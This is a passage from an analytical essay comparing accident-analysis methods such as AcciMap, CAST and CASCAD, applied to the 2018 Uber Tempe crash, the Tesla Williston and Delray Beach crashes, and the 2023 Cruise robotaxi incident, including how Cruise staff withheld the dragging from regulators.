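AcciMap came first because it covered the whole system and was quick and easy to use. CAST also covered every level, but it was complex and slow. The fault tree did best on reliability and on validity, which here means how well a method finds the real underlying causes. Stanton and colleagues wrote that these two are arguably the most important methodological criteria. The guide marks CAST "N/A" (not applicable) on both. Reliability applies to any method, so the entry can only sensibly mean that the raters had no evidence, not that CAST is unreliable.

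### How much weight the ratings can bear

The three raters were three of the paper's four authors. They had done the eight analyses themselves and based the practical ratings partly on that experience. An AcciMap may well be easy for an experienced analyst to draw, but the RAC Foundation needed to know whether police staff could draw one. Stanton and colleagues evidently recognized this problem, since they recommended a pilot study with trained analysts before anyone relied on the method. They also published only one rating per method on each criterion, so readers can't tell how much the three raters differed.

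The criteria favoured AcciMap from the start. Rasmussen devised both AcciMap and the framework from which two of the four sets of criteria came. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's good result on the seven principles is "no surprise". Leveson would probably have included criteria for whether a method records what each controller believed or shows the feedback each one received. The guide lists the lack of cognitive factors (what people knew, noticed and thought) as a limitation of AcciMap, but none of the criteria counts it against the method. It also describes the AcciMap diagram as "quite complex" but rates it highly for simplicity of interpretation.

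There is some evidence that the study was fair, since it did not favour EAST, which Stanton co-created. Stanton and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons in outdoor recreation, defence, rail and road freight favoured AcciMap. However, Salmon or Stanton led the recreation and defence comparisons, which weakens that agreement as evidence.

CAST was also at a disadvantage because the study includes only its control structure. The guide describes the output as a control structure followed by a more detailed analysis of key people, but the study doesn't describe any controller's process model or the context in which it acted. A full analysis would have taken even longer, so the low ratings for speed and ease are probably right, but it's unclear from the study what the extra time would have revealed.

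One team's analysis of one crash also cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The complacency example shows how much this can matter.

Finally, Stanton and colleagues relied on the short preliminary report that the NTSB issued in 2018 and on news sites. They expected later facts to make little difference to the comparison of methods, and they were very likely right about ease of use and training. But their main argument for AcciMap was that it reaches the higher levels of the system, and in early 2019 almost nobody outside Uber knew what had happened at those levels. They therefore had too little evidence about management to test how well AcciMap organises it.

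### Checking the diagrams against the final report

The final report makes it possible to check the AcciMap and the CAST item by item.

| Item in the AcciMap or CAST | What the NTSB found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove | The same | Held |
| Uber switched it off to avoid erratic braking | The two companies' radars could misread each other, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems | Wrong reason |
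| The software identified Herzberg at the third attempt | It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its classification | Wrong |
| The software called for emergency braking, but Volvo's system was off | Uber's software held back the brakes itself | Wrong |
| The safety driver got no alert | An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact | Held in substance |
| She was watching a show | Her phone was streaming one, and she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving | Held |
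| She was monitoring Uber's tablet and recording events on it | She had not touched it for 19 minutes | Wrong for the time of the crash |
| She worked eight-hour shifts alone | She was alone, but had been driving for about 45 minutes and showed no sign of fatigue | Half held |
| There was no street lighting | Six street lights stood near the site, and five were working | Wrong |
| The brick path looked like a crossing | It looked like a path, and the city later removed it | Held |
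| No SAE standard existed for road testing | SAE had published guidelines for it in 2015 | Partly wrong |
| Arizona allowed testing without a permit | The same | Held |
| Herzberg was on her way to a homeless shelter | Investigators could not trace her movements | Unsupported |

The AcciMap's most serious mistake is combining two decisions about the brakes into one. Uber turned off Volvo's braking system because of the technical conflict, and it delayed its own by one second because it feared false alarms. The map gives the fear of false alarms as the reason for turning off Volvo's system. An engineer who relied on the map would restore Volvo's braking, which would be an improvement, but would leave the one-second delay in place. The map also omits that Uber's system would not brake hard merely to soften an impact.

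The mistake about lighting led directly to Stanton and colleagues' recommendation that the city improve the lighting on the road. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators found that the road was considerably brighter than it looks in the car's video, so anyone who judged the lighting from the footage would have underestimated it. Darkness doesn't explain this crash, though better lighting might still be a good idea.

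SAE International's 2015 guidelines covered the training and oversight of safety drivers, the choice of routes, and how a person or the system itself should hand over control, although Stanton and colleagues wrote that Uber had no technical guidance on how to test. The guidelines contained no performance criteria or test procedures, so the AcciMap correctly shows that nobody had set a minimum standard of performance. Writing guidance would be the remedy if none existed, but if it existed and nobody had to follow it, a new document would do little unless a regulator made it compulsory.

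Two of the four signs on the median stood on the edge from which Herzberg stepped into the road. Both faced the road, so a person walking across the median would have approached them from behind. Neither diagram includes this flaw, though the AcciMap lists the signs as small and unlit. The city later made all four double-sided.

Most of the factors the study missed entirely were inside Uber. Neither diagram shows that the software discarded an object's past positions, that Uber went from two people per car to one, that managers rarely watched the recordings, or that the company had no safety department. At the company level, the AcciMap deals with permits and competition. Of the eight analyses, HFACS comes closest to covering these factors, with an entry stating that Uber failed to identify risky behaviour in its testing programme.

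A full CAST would have led an analyst to ask how Uber's supervisors knew what safety drivers were doing. If the evidence didn't contain the answer, the analyst could have left the question open, as Leveson did with dozens of questions about Moerdijk. An AcciMap has no natural place for unanswered questions, so a gap in the evidence looks like a part of the system where nothing went wrong.

Stanton and colleagues' 21 recommendations held up better than the facts. They included putting two people in each test car, properly analysing human and technical risks, and making permits compulsory. Uber had already gone back to using two people per car in December 2018, and the NTSB asked Arizona to require an application before testing. The recommendations held up because they rest on general knowledge about people who supervise automation and would have made sense for almost any company testing on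 public roads.

Uber's software fixes, which did not come from general knowledge, made the system keep an object's past positions after reclassifying it and allow for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew the details of the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the new software would perform in other situations. It is still good evidence that the old software's handling of reclassified objects mattered, a factor that has no box in either the AcciMap or the CAST.

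### An illustration: the CAST entries for Uber's managers

The table below uses the final facts from the NTSB's report to redo the part of the CAST that covers the managers of Uber's self-driving unit. It is an illustration, not the work of Stanton and colleagues or the NTSB. The responsibilities and some of the beliefs are inferences from what the company did.

| Entry | Managers of Uber's self-driving unit |
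|---|---|
| Responsibility | Keep people safe while testing software that they expect to make mistakes; make sure that safety drivers watch the road; replace any protection they remove |
| Unsafe control actions | Gave the work of two people to one; let cars run with Volvo's braking off and their own braking delayed; did not check recordings of safety drivers regularly |
| Process-model flaws | Believed that a tablet made the work simple enough for one person; assumed that the person at the wheel would notice a hazard and take over in time; probably took a lack of complaints as a sign that safety drivers were attentive |
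| Feedback they had | Reports by safety drivers about themselves or colleagues; occasional checks of recordings; crash records; performance reviews |
| Context | Wanted more cars on the road; the head of operations was also the safety manager; 16 supervisors for 254 safety drivers in Tempe |
| Open questions | Who approved the change to one person, and what did they compare it with? Did anyone object? How many recordings did supervisors watch? |

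The feedback available to managers was reassuring. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The crash and incident counts left out the times when a safety driver was looking at a phone and nothing happened to be in the way. A manager who read these figures could reasonably have concluded that the main danger came from other people's driving.

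The feedback about Vasquez was also misleading. She joined Uber as the second person in the car and began working alone in October 2017. Nobody had ever reported or disciplined her, and she received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of that year, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Her managers therefore had good information on how she behaved as a colleague but apparently none on whether she watched the road, although a camera had been filming her.

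Uber had caught 18 safety drivers using phones, but it recorded a check only when it found a violation. Neither the company nor the investigators could therefore work out the violation rate from its records. Catching 18 drivers in 20 recordings would have meant that phone use was an urgent problem, while catching 18 in 5,000 would have meant that the ban was working fairly well.

Besides the obvious recommendation to watch more recordings, a CAST analyst would recommend that supervisors check a random sample, log every check whether or not it finds anything, and report the share of driving time that operators spend looking away from the road. Someone outside the operations team should receive that figure and have the authority to stop testing. The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, which ought to include similar measures, but the recommendation left the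 details to the company.

### Did control fail more than feedback?

These entries don't support Stanton and colleagues' conclusion that the failures were mainly failures of control. Uber's managers had plenty of controls. Besides banning phones, they limited driving hours and required safety drivers to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Training took three weeks and included a written test and a driving test. But the managers had no regular information on whether drivers followed the rules once they were alone in the car.

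Uber's own remedies after the crash also strengthened both feedback and control. The company added feedback by installing a camera system that sounds a chime when a safety driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also let any employee report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. It strengthened its controls by turning Volvo's braking back on and removing the delay. Returning to two people per car did both, since the second person can take over some of the work and see what the first is doing.

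Elsewhere in the system, both control and feedback failed. Turning off Volvo's system was a control failure. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes, a control failure, and did not alert the safety driver, a feedback failure. The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software discarded the information. Arizona had hardly any rules for testing and received no information from companies whose cars had someone inside.

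Some failures could be classed as either control failures or feedback failures. If supervisors don't watch the recordings, managers lack feedback about drivers, but somebody has also failed to make the supervisors do their job. The count of each type therefore depends a good deal on how the analyst sorts them, and one team's count should not carry much weight.

Stanton and colleagues probably found mostly control failures because these are easier to see from outside a company. Journalists report missing laws and disabled brakes, but only people inside the company could tell whether a supervisor in Tempe ever looked at a recording. Anyone who applies CAST to public sources soon after a crash will tend to get the same result, regardless of what actually happened.

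### Two readings that start elsewhere

In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, began with documents about the crash instead of a diagram with levels. He collected 48, including investigation files, Uber's own publications and detailed news reports. He labelled everything relevant in each one, then compared and combined the labels into a few broader ideas, a method social scientists call constant comparative analysis. It produced five domains of risk, which he calls structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

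Macrae's domains can prompt different questions from AcciMap's levels. The epistemic domain concerns knowledge, and an AcciMap has no level for what an organisation knew or how it found out. Uber's missing record of how many recordings it had checked would fit naturally in the epistemic domain, but on an AcciMap it would be another box under operational management.

The approach has its own weaknesses. Macrae read the material with existing theories of accidents in mind, including Leveson's, so his domains did not come from the documents alone. He also built them from a single crash. Other cases are needed to show whether they are the right domains and whether any are missing.

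Macrae's wider reading did turn up facts directly relevant to Uber's managers. He cites press reports that safety drivers felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible, and that the company did not always act quickly on safety concerns. Safety drivers and other staff could not halt testing if they saw a problem. Engineers could put new software on public roads without it first passing a defined set of track tests. If the mileage reports are accurate, they add an important factor to the context row in the table above, because a safety driver under that pressure has a reason not to report a problem that would take the car off the road. The evidence for the pressure is weaker than for the rest of the table, since it comes from journalists' interviews with staff.

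Macrae also reports a police calculation that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace. Similarly, in the 17 variations of Volvo's simulation in which its system avoided her, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its path and did not have to stop. Even modest braking a few seconds earlier would probably have saved her, so the software's early mistakes matter more than the last second of the delay.

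Appicharla has also analysed the crash and applied its lessons to automated trains. Some lessons transfer easily, such as that a railway that takes a second person out of the cab, or delays automatic braking because of false alarms, should ask what will replace that safeguard. Others are harder to transfer because a train cannot steer around people and takes far longer to stop than a car. At Tempe, an attentive person could have prevented the collision with about two seconds to react. On a fast train, the same person could do very little in that time, so safety depends much more on keeping people off the track.

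## A version of CAST for automated driving, tried on the 2016 Tesla crash

Stanton and colleagues tried eight general-purpose methods on the Tempe crash. Stephanie Alvarez had already extended CAST into a method specifically for automated driving, called CASCAD, in her doctoral thesis, *Safety Benefit Assessment, Vehicle Trial Safety and Crash Analysis of Automated Driving* (2017). She illustrated it with the crash that killed a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016.

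Alvarez doubted that the usual concepts of road safety could handle the changes that automation brings at every level of the road system. She applied STAMP to the problem in three ways, one of which was CASCAD. In the other two, she used STPA to draw up questions about how a "highway pilot", an automated system for motorway driving, would affect safety, and to work out how developers could keep road trials safe.

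### What CASCAD adds to CAST

CASCAD uses CAST as its framework. Alvarez added elements of existing crash-analysis methods and new guidance for crashes that involve automated driving.

CAST had to be adapted for road crashes because an analyst using it asks the same questions about a driver as about the operator of a chemical plant. It offers nothing specific to driving, such as what a driver has to notice at a junction or how long people take to react. Crash researchers have studied these things for decades. They separate the part of the driving task that went wrong, such as not seeing a vehicle, from the condition that explains it, such as low alertness. An analyst who makes that distinction will go on to ask why the driver did not see the truck.

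Crash analysis methods are normally based on the assumption that a person is driving. When software misses a truck, fatigue can't be the cause, so the analyst has to look for the explanation in its sensors, its rules and the people who wrote them. Software can also lead to a new kind of human failure, in which a driver trusts it too much because he doesn't know its limits. To explain that failure, an analyst has to ask who set the limits and how the driver was supposed to learn about them, and CAST is well suited to such questions.

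This version keeps the order of steps in CAST. Knowledge about driving should be most useful at the start, for working out who or what was steering, braking and monitoring the road at each second, and later for the entries on the driver and the software.

Alvarez presented the Williston analysis as an illustration, based on the information available, and concluded that the approach has potential. The evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Applying a method to one crash, as its designer did here, shows that it can produce an analysis, but not whether it finds more than plain CAST would or whether another analyst would find the same things.

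### The crash near Williston

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, with Autopilot steering and controlling the speed. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. The car travelled another 910 feet and broke a utility pole before stopping in front of a house.

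*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Tesla's first statement, which said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the white trailer "against a brightly lit sky". This is a weak explanation of why the driver missed it, because the afternoon was clear and the sun was high and behind him. A witness who was following the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem and that nothing blocked the two drivers' view of each other.

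Brown also had plenty of time to react. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) estimated about seven seconds, and simulations of the truck's path gave at least 10.4 seconds. Neither he nor the car braked or steered.

He had used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. During that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, each time after a warning. NHTSA's slides on the case (2018) list seven visual warnings and six chimes. His last recorded action was setting the cruise speed to 74 mph, just under two minutes before the crash. Investigators found no conclusive evidence on his devices to support an allegation that he was watching a video.

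### What the NTSB found

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor, which let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. According to Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017), the NTSB's chairman said that the system's limitations had played a "major role".

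The report's description of how Tesla restricted the use of Autopilot is its most useful part for a control analysis. The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the car enforces, from soft constraints, which are warnings in the manual and on the screen.

One hard constraint was the check on the driver. The car measured turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough to register. If it detected nothing for a while, it showed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime. If the driver still did nothing, it stopped in its lane with the hazard lights on. Above 45 mph, the first message appeared after one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At Brown's speed, a car covers more than six miles in five minutes. He could restart the sequence by touching the wheel.

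Another hard constraint limited the car's speed. The software treated US-27A as a "preferred" road and allowed up to 90 mph on it. Earlier in the trip Brown had probably used State Road 24, which has no central divider. The software treated that road as "non-preferred" and restricted the car to 5 mph over the speed limit.

The limit on where drivers could use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only a soft constraint. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to use it only on "highways and limited-access roads". Traffic can join a limited-access road only by ramps. US-27A is not one, because it has junctions where vehicles turn across the traffic, but it is a highway. Another sentence in the manual specified highways with entry and exit ramps, which ruled out US-27A. A driver would have had to find that sentence in a ten-page section with 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

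### Who could have prevented it

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* uses the Williston crash to show that safety constraints belong to the whole system, and that somebody has to divide the job of enforcing them among the parties involved. In the control structure for this crash, NHTSA oversees Tesla, Tesla controls what the software can do, and the software and the driver control the car together. The truck driver and the road authority are on a separate branch. The illustration below applies CAST's questions to these controllers using the investigators' facts, and is not Alvarez's own analysis.

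The constraint is that whenever a car steers itself on a road where vehicles can cross its path, someone or something must watch for them.

The driver's unsafe control action was not braking. His process model is harder to establish because he died. He may have believed that the car would deal with crossing traffic, or he may not have thought about it. The warnings may have influenced what he believed. Over 41 minutes, the car repeatedly warned him to put his hands on the wheel, and the warnings stopped when he touched it. Neither the warnings nor their stopping depended on whether he was looking at the road.

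The software's process model of the driver contained very little, since it treated a hand on the wheel as a sign of attention. Its model of the road was also wrong. The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing". No part had failed, and investigators found nothing wrong with the forward collision warning or automatic emergency braking.

Tesla's cars could already behave differently on different types of road, and the company used this ability to limit speed. But it left the more important decision, whether Autosteer should run at all on a road with crossing traffic, to the driver. The evidence doesn't show why. An analyst would want to know whether anyone at Tesla had proposed blocking Autosteer on such roads, and what the company knew about where its customers were using it. Tesla's cars could send performance data back over the network,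 but the company could not give the NTSB the crashed car's route.

The truck driver first told NHTSA's investigators that he did not see the Tesla. In a second interview, he said he had come to a full stop, seen nothing coming, and noticed the car come over the rise only while he was accelerating. But the witness saw the Tesla come over the rise before the truck began to turn. The truck driver tested positive for cannabis, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to give way.

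NHTSA, the regulator, opened a defect investigation seven weeks after the crash and closed it in January 2017, having found no defect. That was a reasonable answer to the question it had asked, since the system was working as designed, but the finding left open whether the design was safe on that kind of road.

NHTSA also depended on Tesla for feedback. Its investigators had no tool that could read the car's data. A Tesla representative had removed the logs before the investigators heard of the crash, and the company later gave them a translated copy. In the defect inquiry, NHTSA used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to calculate that crash rates had fallen by about 40 per cent after Tesla installed Autosteer. In Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, an analyst named Whitfield explains that NHTSA had counted some missing mileage as zero, mostly for the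 period before Autosteer, which made the earlier crash rate look too high. Whitfield needed a lawyer's help to get the data, which took 641 days.

By then the figure had been in use for a long time. When the NTSB criticised Autopilot in September 2017, Tesla replied that NHTSA had found the system reduced accident rates by 40 per cent, according to AFP's *Tesla system partly to blame in fatal 2016 crash* (2017). So Tesla had supplied the data, NHTSA had calculated a reassuring figure from it, and Tesla then cited that figure as independent evidence. An AcciMap drawn to HPOG's rules could not show this loop.

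### Ergin's root cause

Ergin (2022), in *One of the First Fatalities of a Self-Driving Car*, analysed the same crash with two conventional techniques, using NHTSA's special crash investigation as the source. One was the Five Whys, in which the analyst starts from the accident and asks "why?" until reaching a root cause. Ergin found that the driver did not try to avoid the truck because he was distracted and failed to see it. He was distracted because the automation left him too little to do and he relied on it too much. The root cause was that nobody had informed the driver well enough about the system's limits, or that he was not aware of them.

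The technique follows a single path, so the first answer strongly affects the rest of the analysis. "Because the truck turned in front of the car" would have been at least as good an answer to the first question, and would have led to the truck driver and the junction. Ergin mentions the failure to give way but leaves it out of the chain.

The evidence for the root cause is also weak. Ergin doesn't show what the driver had read or knew, and Tesla had put its warnings in the manual. If the manual was confusing, the remedy is a better manual, but better information would have made little difference if he knew the limits and had stopped thinking about them after many uneventful miles. Ergin recommends that manufacturers and public campaigns do more to make drivers aware of the limits, and that manufacturers find a more reliable way of getting drivers to take over.

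The other technique, barrier analysis, involves listing the defences that should have prevented the crash and checking whether each one worked. Ergin lists seven, all of which failed: the speed limit, the warning to disengaged drivers, the driver's awareness, his control of the wheel, the collision warning, his steering or braking, and automatic emergency braking. Three of these failures amount to the same fact, that he was not paying attention.

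Ergin lists the disengagement warning as a failed barrier because not enough time had passed for another warning to appear, which comes close to identifying the design problem. A CAST analyst would say the warning worked as Tesla designed it, and would ask who chose the interval between warnings. A barrier analysis also covers only barriers that exist. Nobody had built one to keep Autosteer off roads with crossing traffic, so Ergin's list doesn't include it.

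| Factor | NTSB | Ergin |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver did not give way | Probable cause | Mentioned, but not in either analysis |
| Car driver's inattention | Probable cause | A step in the Five Whys; failed barriers |
| Overreliance on the automation | Probable cause | A step in the Five Whys |
| Driver unaware of the system's limits | Not in the statement of cause | Root cause |
| Long intervals between warnings | Part of the design that contributed | Failed barrier |
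| Use on unsuitable roads | Contributing factor and safety issue | Only in the discussion, as a possible example of roads that don't suit the technology |
| No response from collision warning or emergency braking | Listed among factors that did not affect the crash | Two failed barriers |
| Speeding | Not in the statement of cause | Failed barrier |
| Poor data on crashes and on miles driven with automation | Two safety issues | A general call for transparent data |
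| No radio link between the vehicles | Safety issue | Not mentioned |

Ergin and the NTSB agree on the facts about the emergency braking but classify it differently. Ergin counts it as an equipment failure because it did not stop the car. The NTSB does not, presumably because the equipment was never meant to detect crossing traffic. Both positions make sense, but calling it a failure will lead an engineer to look for a fault that did not exist.

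Ergin acknowledges that the barriers depend on the researcher's interpretation and that others might identify different ones. The same is true of the controllers in a CAST analysis. For example, an analyst has to decide whether to include the road authority, which the reading above barely uses.

### The same crash again

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a truck crossing US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver of the car. The car passed under the trailer, lost its roof and coasted 1,680 feet. In *Partial Automation Investigations*, a list of its cases, the NTSB notes that the sequence "closely resembles the Williston crash". The details are in its *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

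Autopilot was on, and the car was travelling at 69 mph where the limit was 55. Its collision warning and emergency braking did not activate. The truck driver had slowed but not stopped at a stop sign. He thought an approaching car had flickered its lights to let him cross, but the Tesla's records show its lights had not changed. Thirty-four side roads and driveways join the highway over the surrounding five miles. The manual's instructions were still to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads".

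After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other manufacturers for better sensing of driver engagement and for safeguards that would limit the automation to the conditions it was designed for. Tesla said in 2017 that it would evaluate the recommendations. By September 2019, when the NTSB reported on another Autopilot crash, Tesla's answer was that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings, according to Fortune (2019).

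Adjusting the warning intervals could hardly have helped at Delray Beach. The driver switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. To be useful, a warning based on the steering wheel would have had to sound within a few seconds. A hard limit on the types of road where Autosteer works would have stopped him from switching it on there. He might still have used cruise control, which he had turned on first, and been just as inattentive. But he would have had to steer, which is difficult to do for long without looking at the road.

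The two crashes are alike mostly in their geometry. At Williston, Brown had Autopilot on for most of 41 minutes and had at least seven seconds to see the truck. The Delray Beach driver had Autosteer on for less than ten seconds. It was still dark, with no street lighting near the junction, and the truck began to cross only about four seconds before the impact. At 69 mph, a car covers about 400 feet in that time, not much more than a driver needs to react and stop. Although "prolonged disengagement" explains a good deal about Williston, it explains very little about Delray Beach. The driver there was not talking or texting on his phone, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot.

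The NTSB's statement of cause for Delray Beach nevertheless begins much as the one for Williston did, with a truck driver who failed to give way and a car driver who was inattentive because he relied too much on automation. It then goes further up the system, to Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers build in such limits.

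A list of causes can therefore include the regulator, but the NTSB's did so only after the second crash. In 2017 the NTSB had addressed recommendations to NHTSA without naming it in the statement of cause. An analyst who drew the control structure after Williston would have had to write an entry for NHTSA and ask what it could do about a system that was unsafe on some roads but had no defect. The structure also helps explain why the recommendations had so little effect. The NTSB had identified the problem but could only recommend changes. NHTSA could order a recall, but it had looked for a defect and found none. Tesla could have changed the software at any time, but it believed, or at least said, that attentive drivers were the answer.

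This explains the repeat better than two similar lists do, but it has limits. The NTSB found the problem with road types in 2017 without any formal model, so the lack of a better diagnosis does not explain the second crash. Chance and the amount of traffic may also account for some of the repeat. About 100 large vehicles a day use the farm entrance at Delray Beach, and seven crashes had happened at or near that junction between 2010 and 2014. As more Teslas shared such roads with more trucks, another crash of this kind became more likely even if nothing else had changed. The control structure shows how the crash could happen again, but an analyst would need the miles driven with Autosteer on such roads to say whether it happened more often than it does to ordinary cars. The Williston report listed exposure data of that kind as one of its safety issues.

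NHTSA eventually treated weak driver monitoring as grounds for a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and added more checks on drivers who use Autosteer, including those who use it away from limited-access highways. Drivers could still switch it on outside those highways.

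## Robotaxi incidents with no driver aboard

In the crashes at Tempe and near Williston, a person in the driver's seat could have braked. When that seat is empty, another person or a system has to watch the road, notice a collision, decide whether the car may move and call an ambulance.

Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors (GM), began running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021. The table shows who or what took over the safety driver's tasks.

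| What a safety driver can do | Who could do it at Cruise |
|---|---|
| Watch the road and brake | The software; nobody supervised each car continuously from a distance |
| Feel or hear a collision | The software, then remote assistance staff in Arizona once the car had connected to them |
| Decide whether the car may move | The software, or remote staff if the software waited for them |
| Call the emergency services | Remote staff |
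| Tell the company what happened | Remote staff, and support workers sent to the scene |

A person in the seat could do all of this without a radio link. Remote staff know only what the car's cameras and microphones send them, and they can control only what the software leaves to them. Managers and regulators can take the whole fleet off the road, but far too slowly to help in any one crash. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permit to drive without a safety driver, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave permission to charge fares. Both had more power over Cruise than Arizona had used over Uber.

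### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a Cruise robotaxi with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light near Market Street in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both pulled away. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, facing oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

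The figures below come from the engineering firm Exponent's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, and from a timeline that Koopman (2024) assembled from it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
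| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | | It sets off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, 20 feet further on, having reached 7.7 mph |

The software chose its response to a collision partly based on the other object's last known position. The robotaxi's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for this one it was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the map had the lane's edge in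 the wrong place. The software therefore did not register the position as a valid place to stop, and the car moved off after a twentieth of a second.

A camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The decision that ended the dragging also came from a wrong process model. Her body obstructed one of the wheels, which then spun at a different speed from the others. According to Luu, a software writer who published detailed notes on the reports, the system attributed the difference to a failed sensor and stopped the car, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

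### Whether the robotaxi could have avoided her

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would have needed just over another second to stop, for a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan's impact. But Exponent puts the response time for an expected hazard at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, so by the same arithmetic, a driver already worried about the woman stranded in the next lane could have stopped just in time.

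Exponent also wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been early enough, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that.

Koopman's argument from the 0.78-second figure that the robotaxi could have stopped holds only for a car that brakes the instant a person lands in front of it, and this one took about half a second to respond. Koopman's criticism of the robotaxi's earlier behavior is stronger. The robotaxi accelerated by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was in its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law tells drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software had also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent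 with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

Nobody disputes the comparison with a human driver for what happened next. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Some people working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging within an hour. One remote assistance worker later told a colleague, "You could see and hear the bumps", and another said the car was already pulling over. According to Koopman, the workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, but Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues the next morning that the car had moved before they connected. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had travelled.

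None of this reached the people managing the crisis that night. They had a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging. Their online "war room" grew from about 20 people to more than 200, who soon focused on news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the robotaxi came to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

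At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved on with the pedestrian underneath, and he posted this to the war room. Senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct their public statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had come to a "complete stop".

That day Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, with Wood presenting from a home computer. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. The connection kept failing, the officials did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise raised it. In a fourth meeting, with the city's transport, police and fire departments, the video played properly. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes.

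NHTSA received the full video within hours, but the DMV got it only on 13 October, three days after asking for it in writing. A paralegal prepared Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA with little supervision. Both left out the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of what happens after a crash.

On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It had two injury reports from Cruise and had found videos of two other incidents on public websites. On 24 October the DMV suspended the driverless permit, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the DMV had learned of it from another government agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

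Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for leaving out key details and had offered to pay $75,000.

### What the two commissioned reports covered

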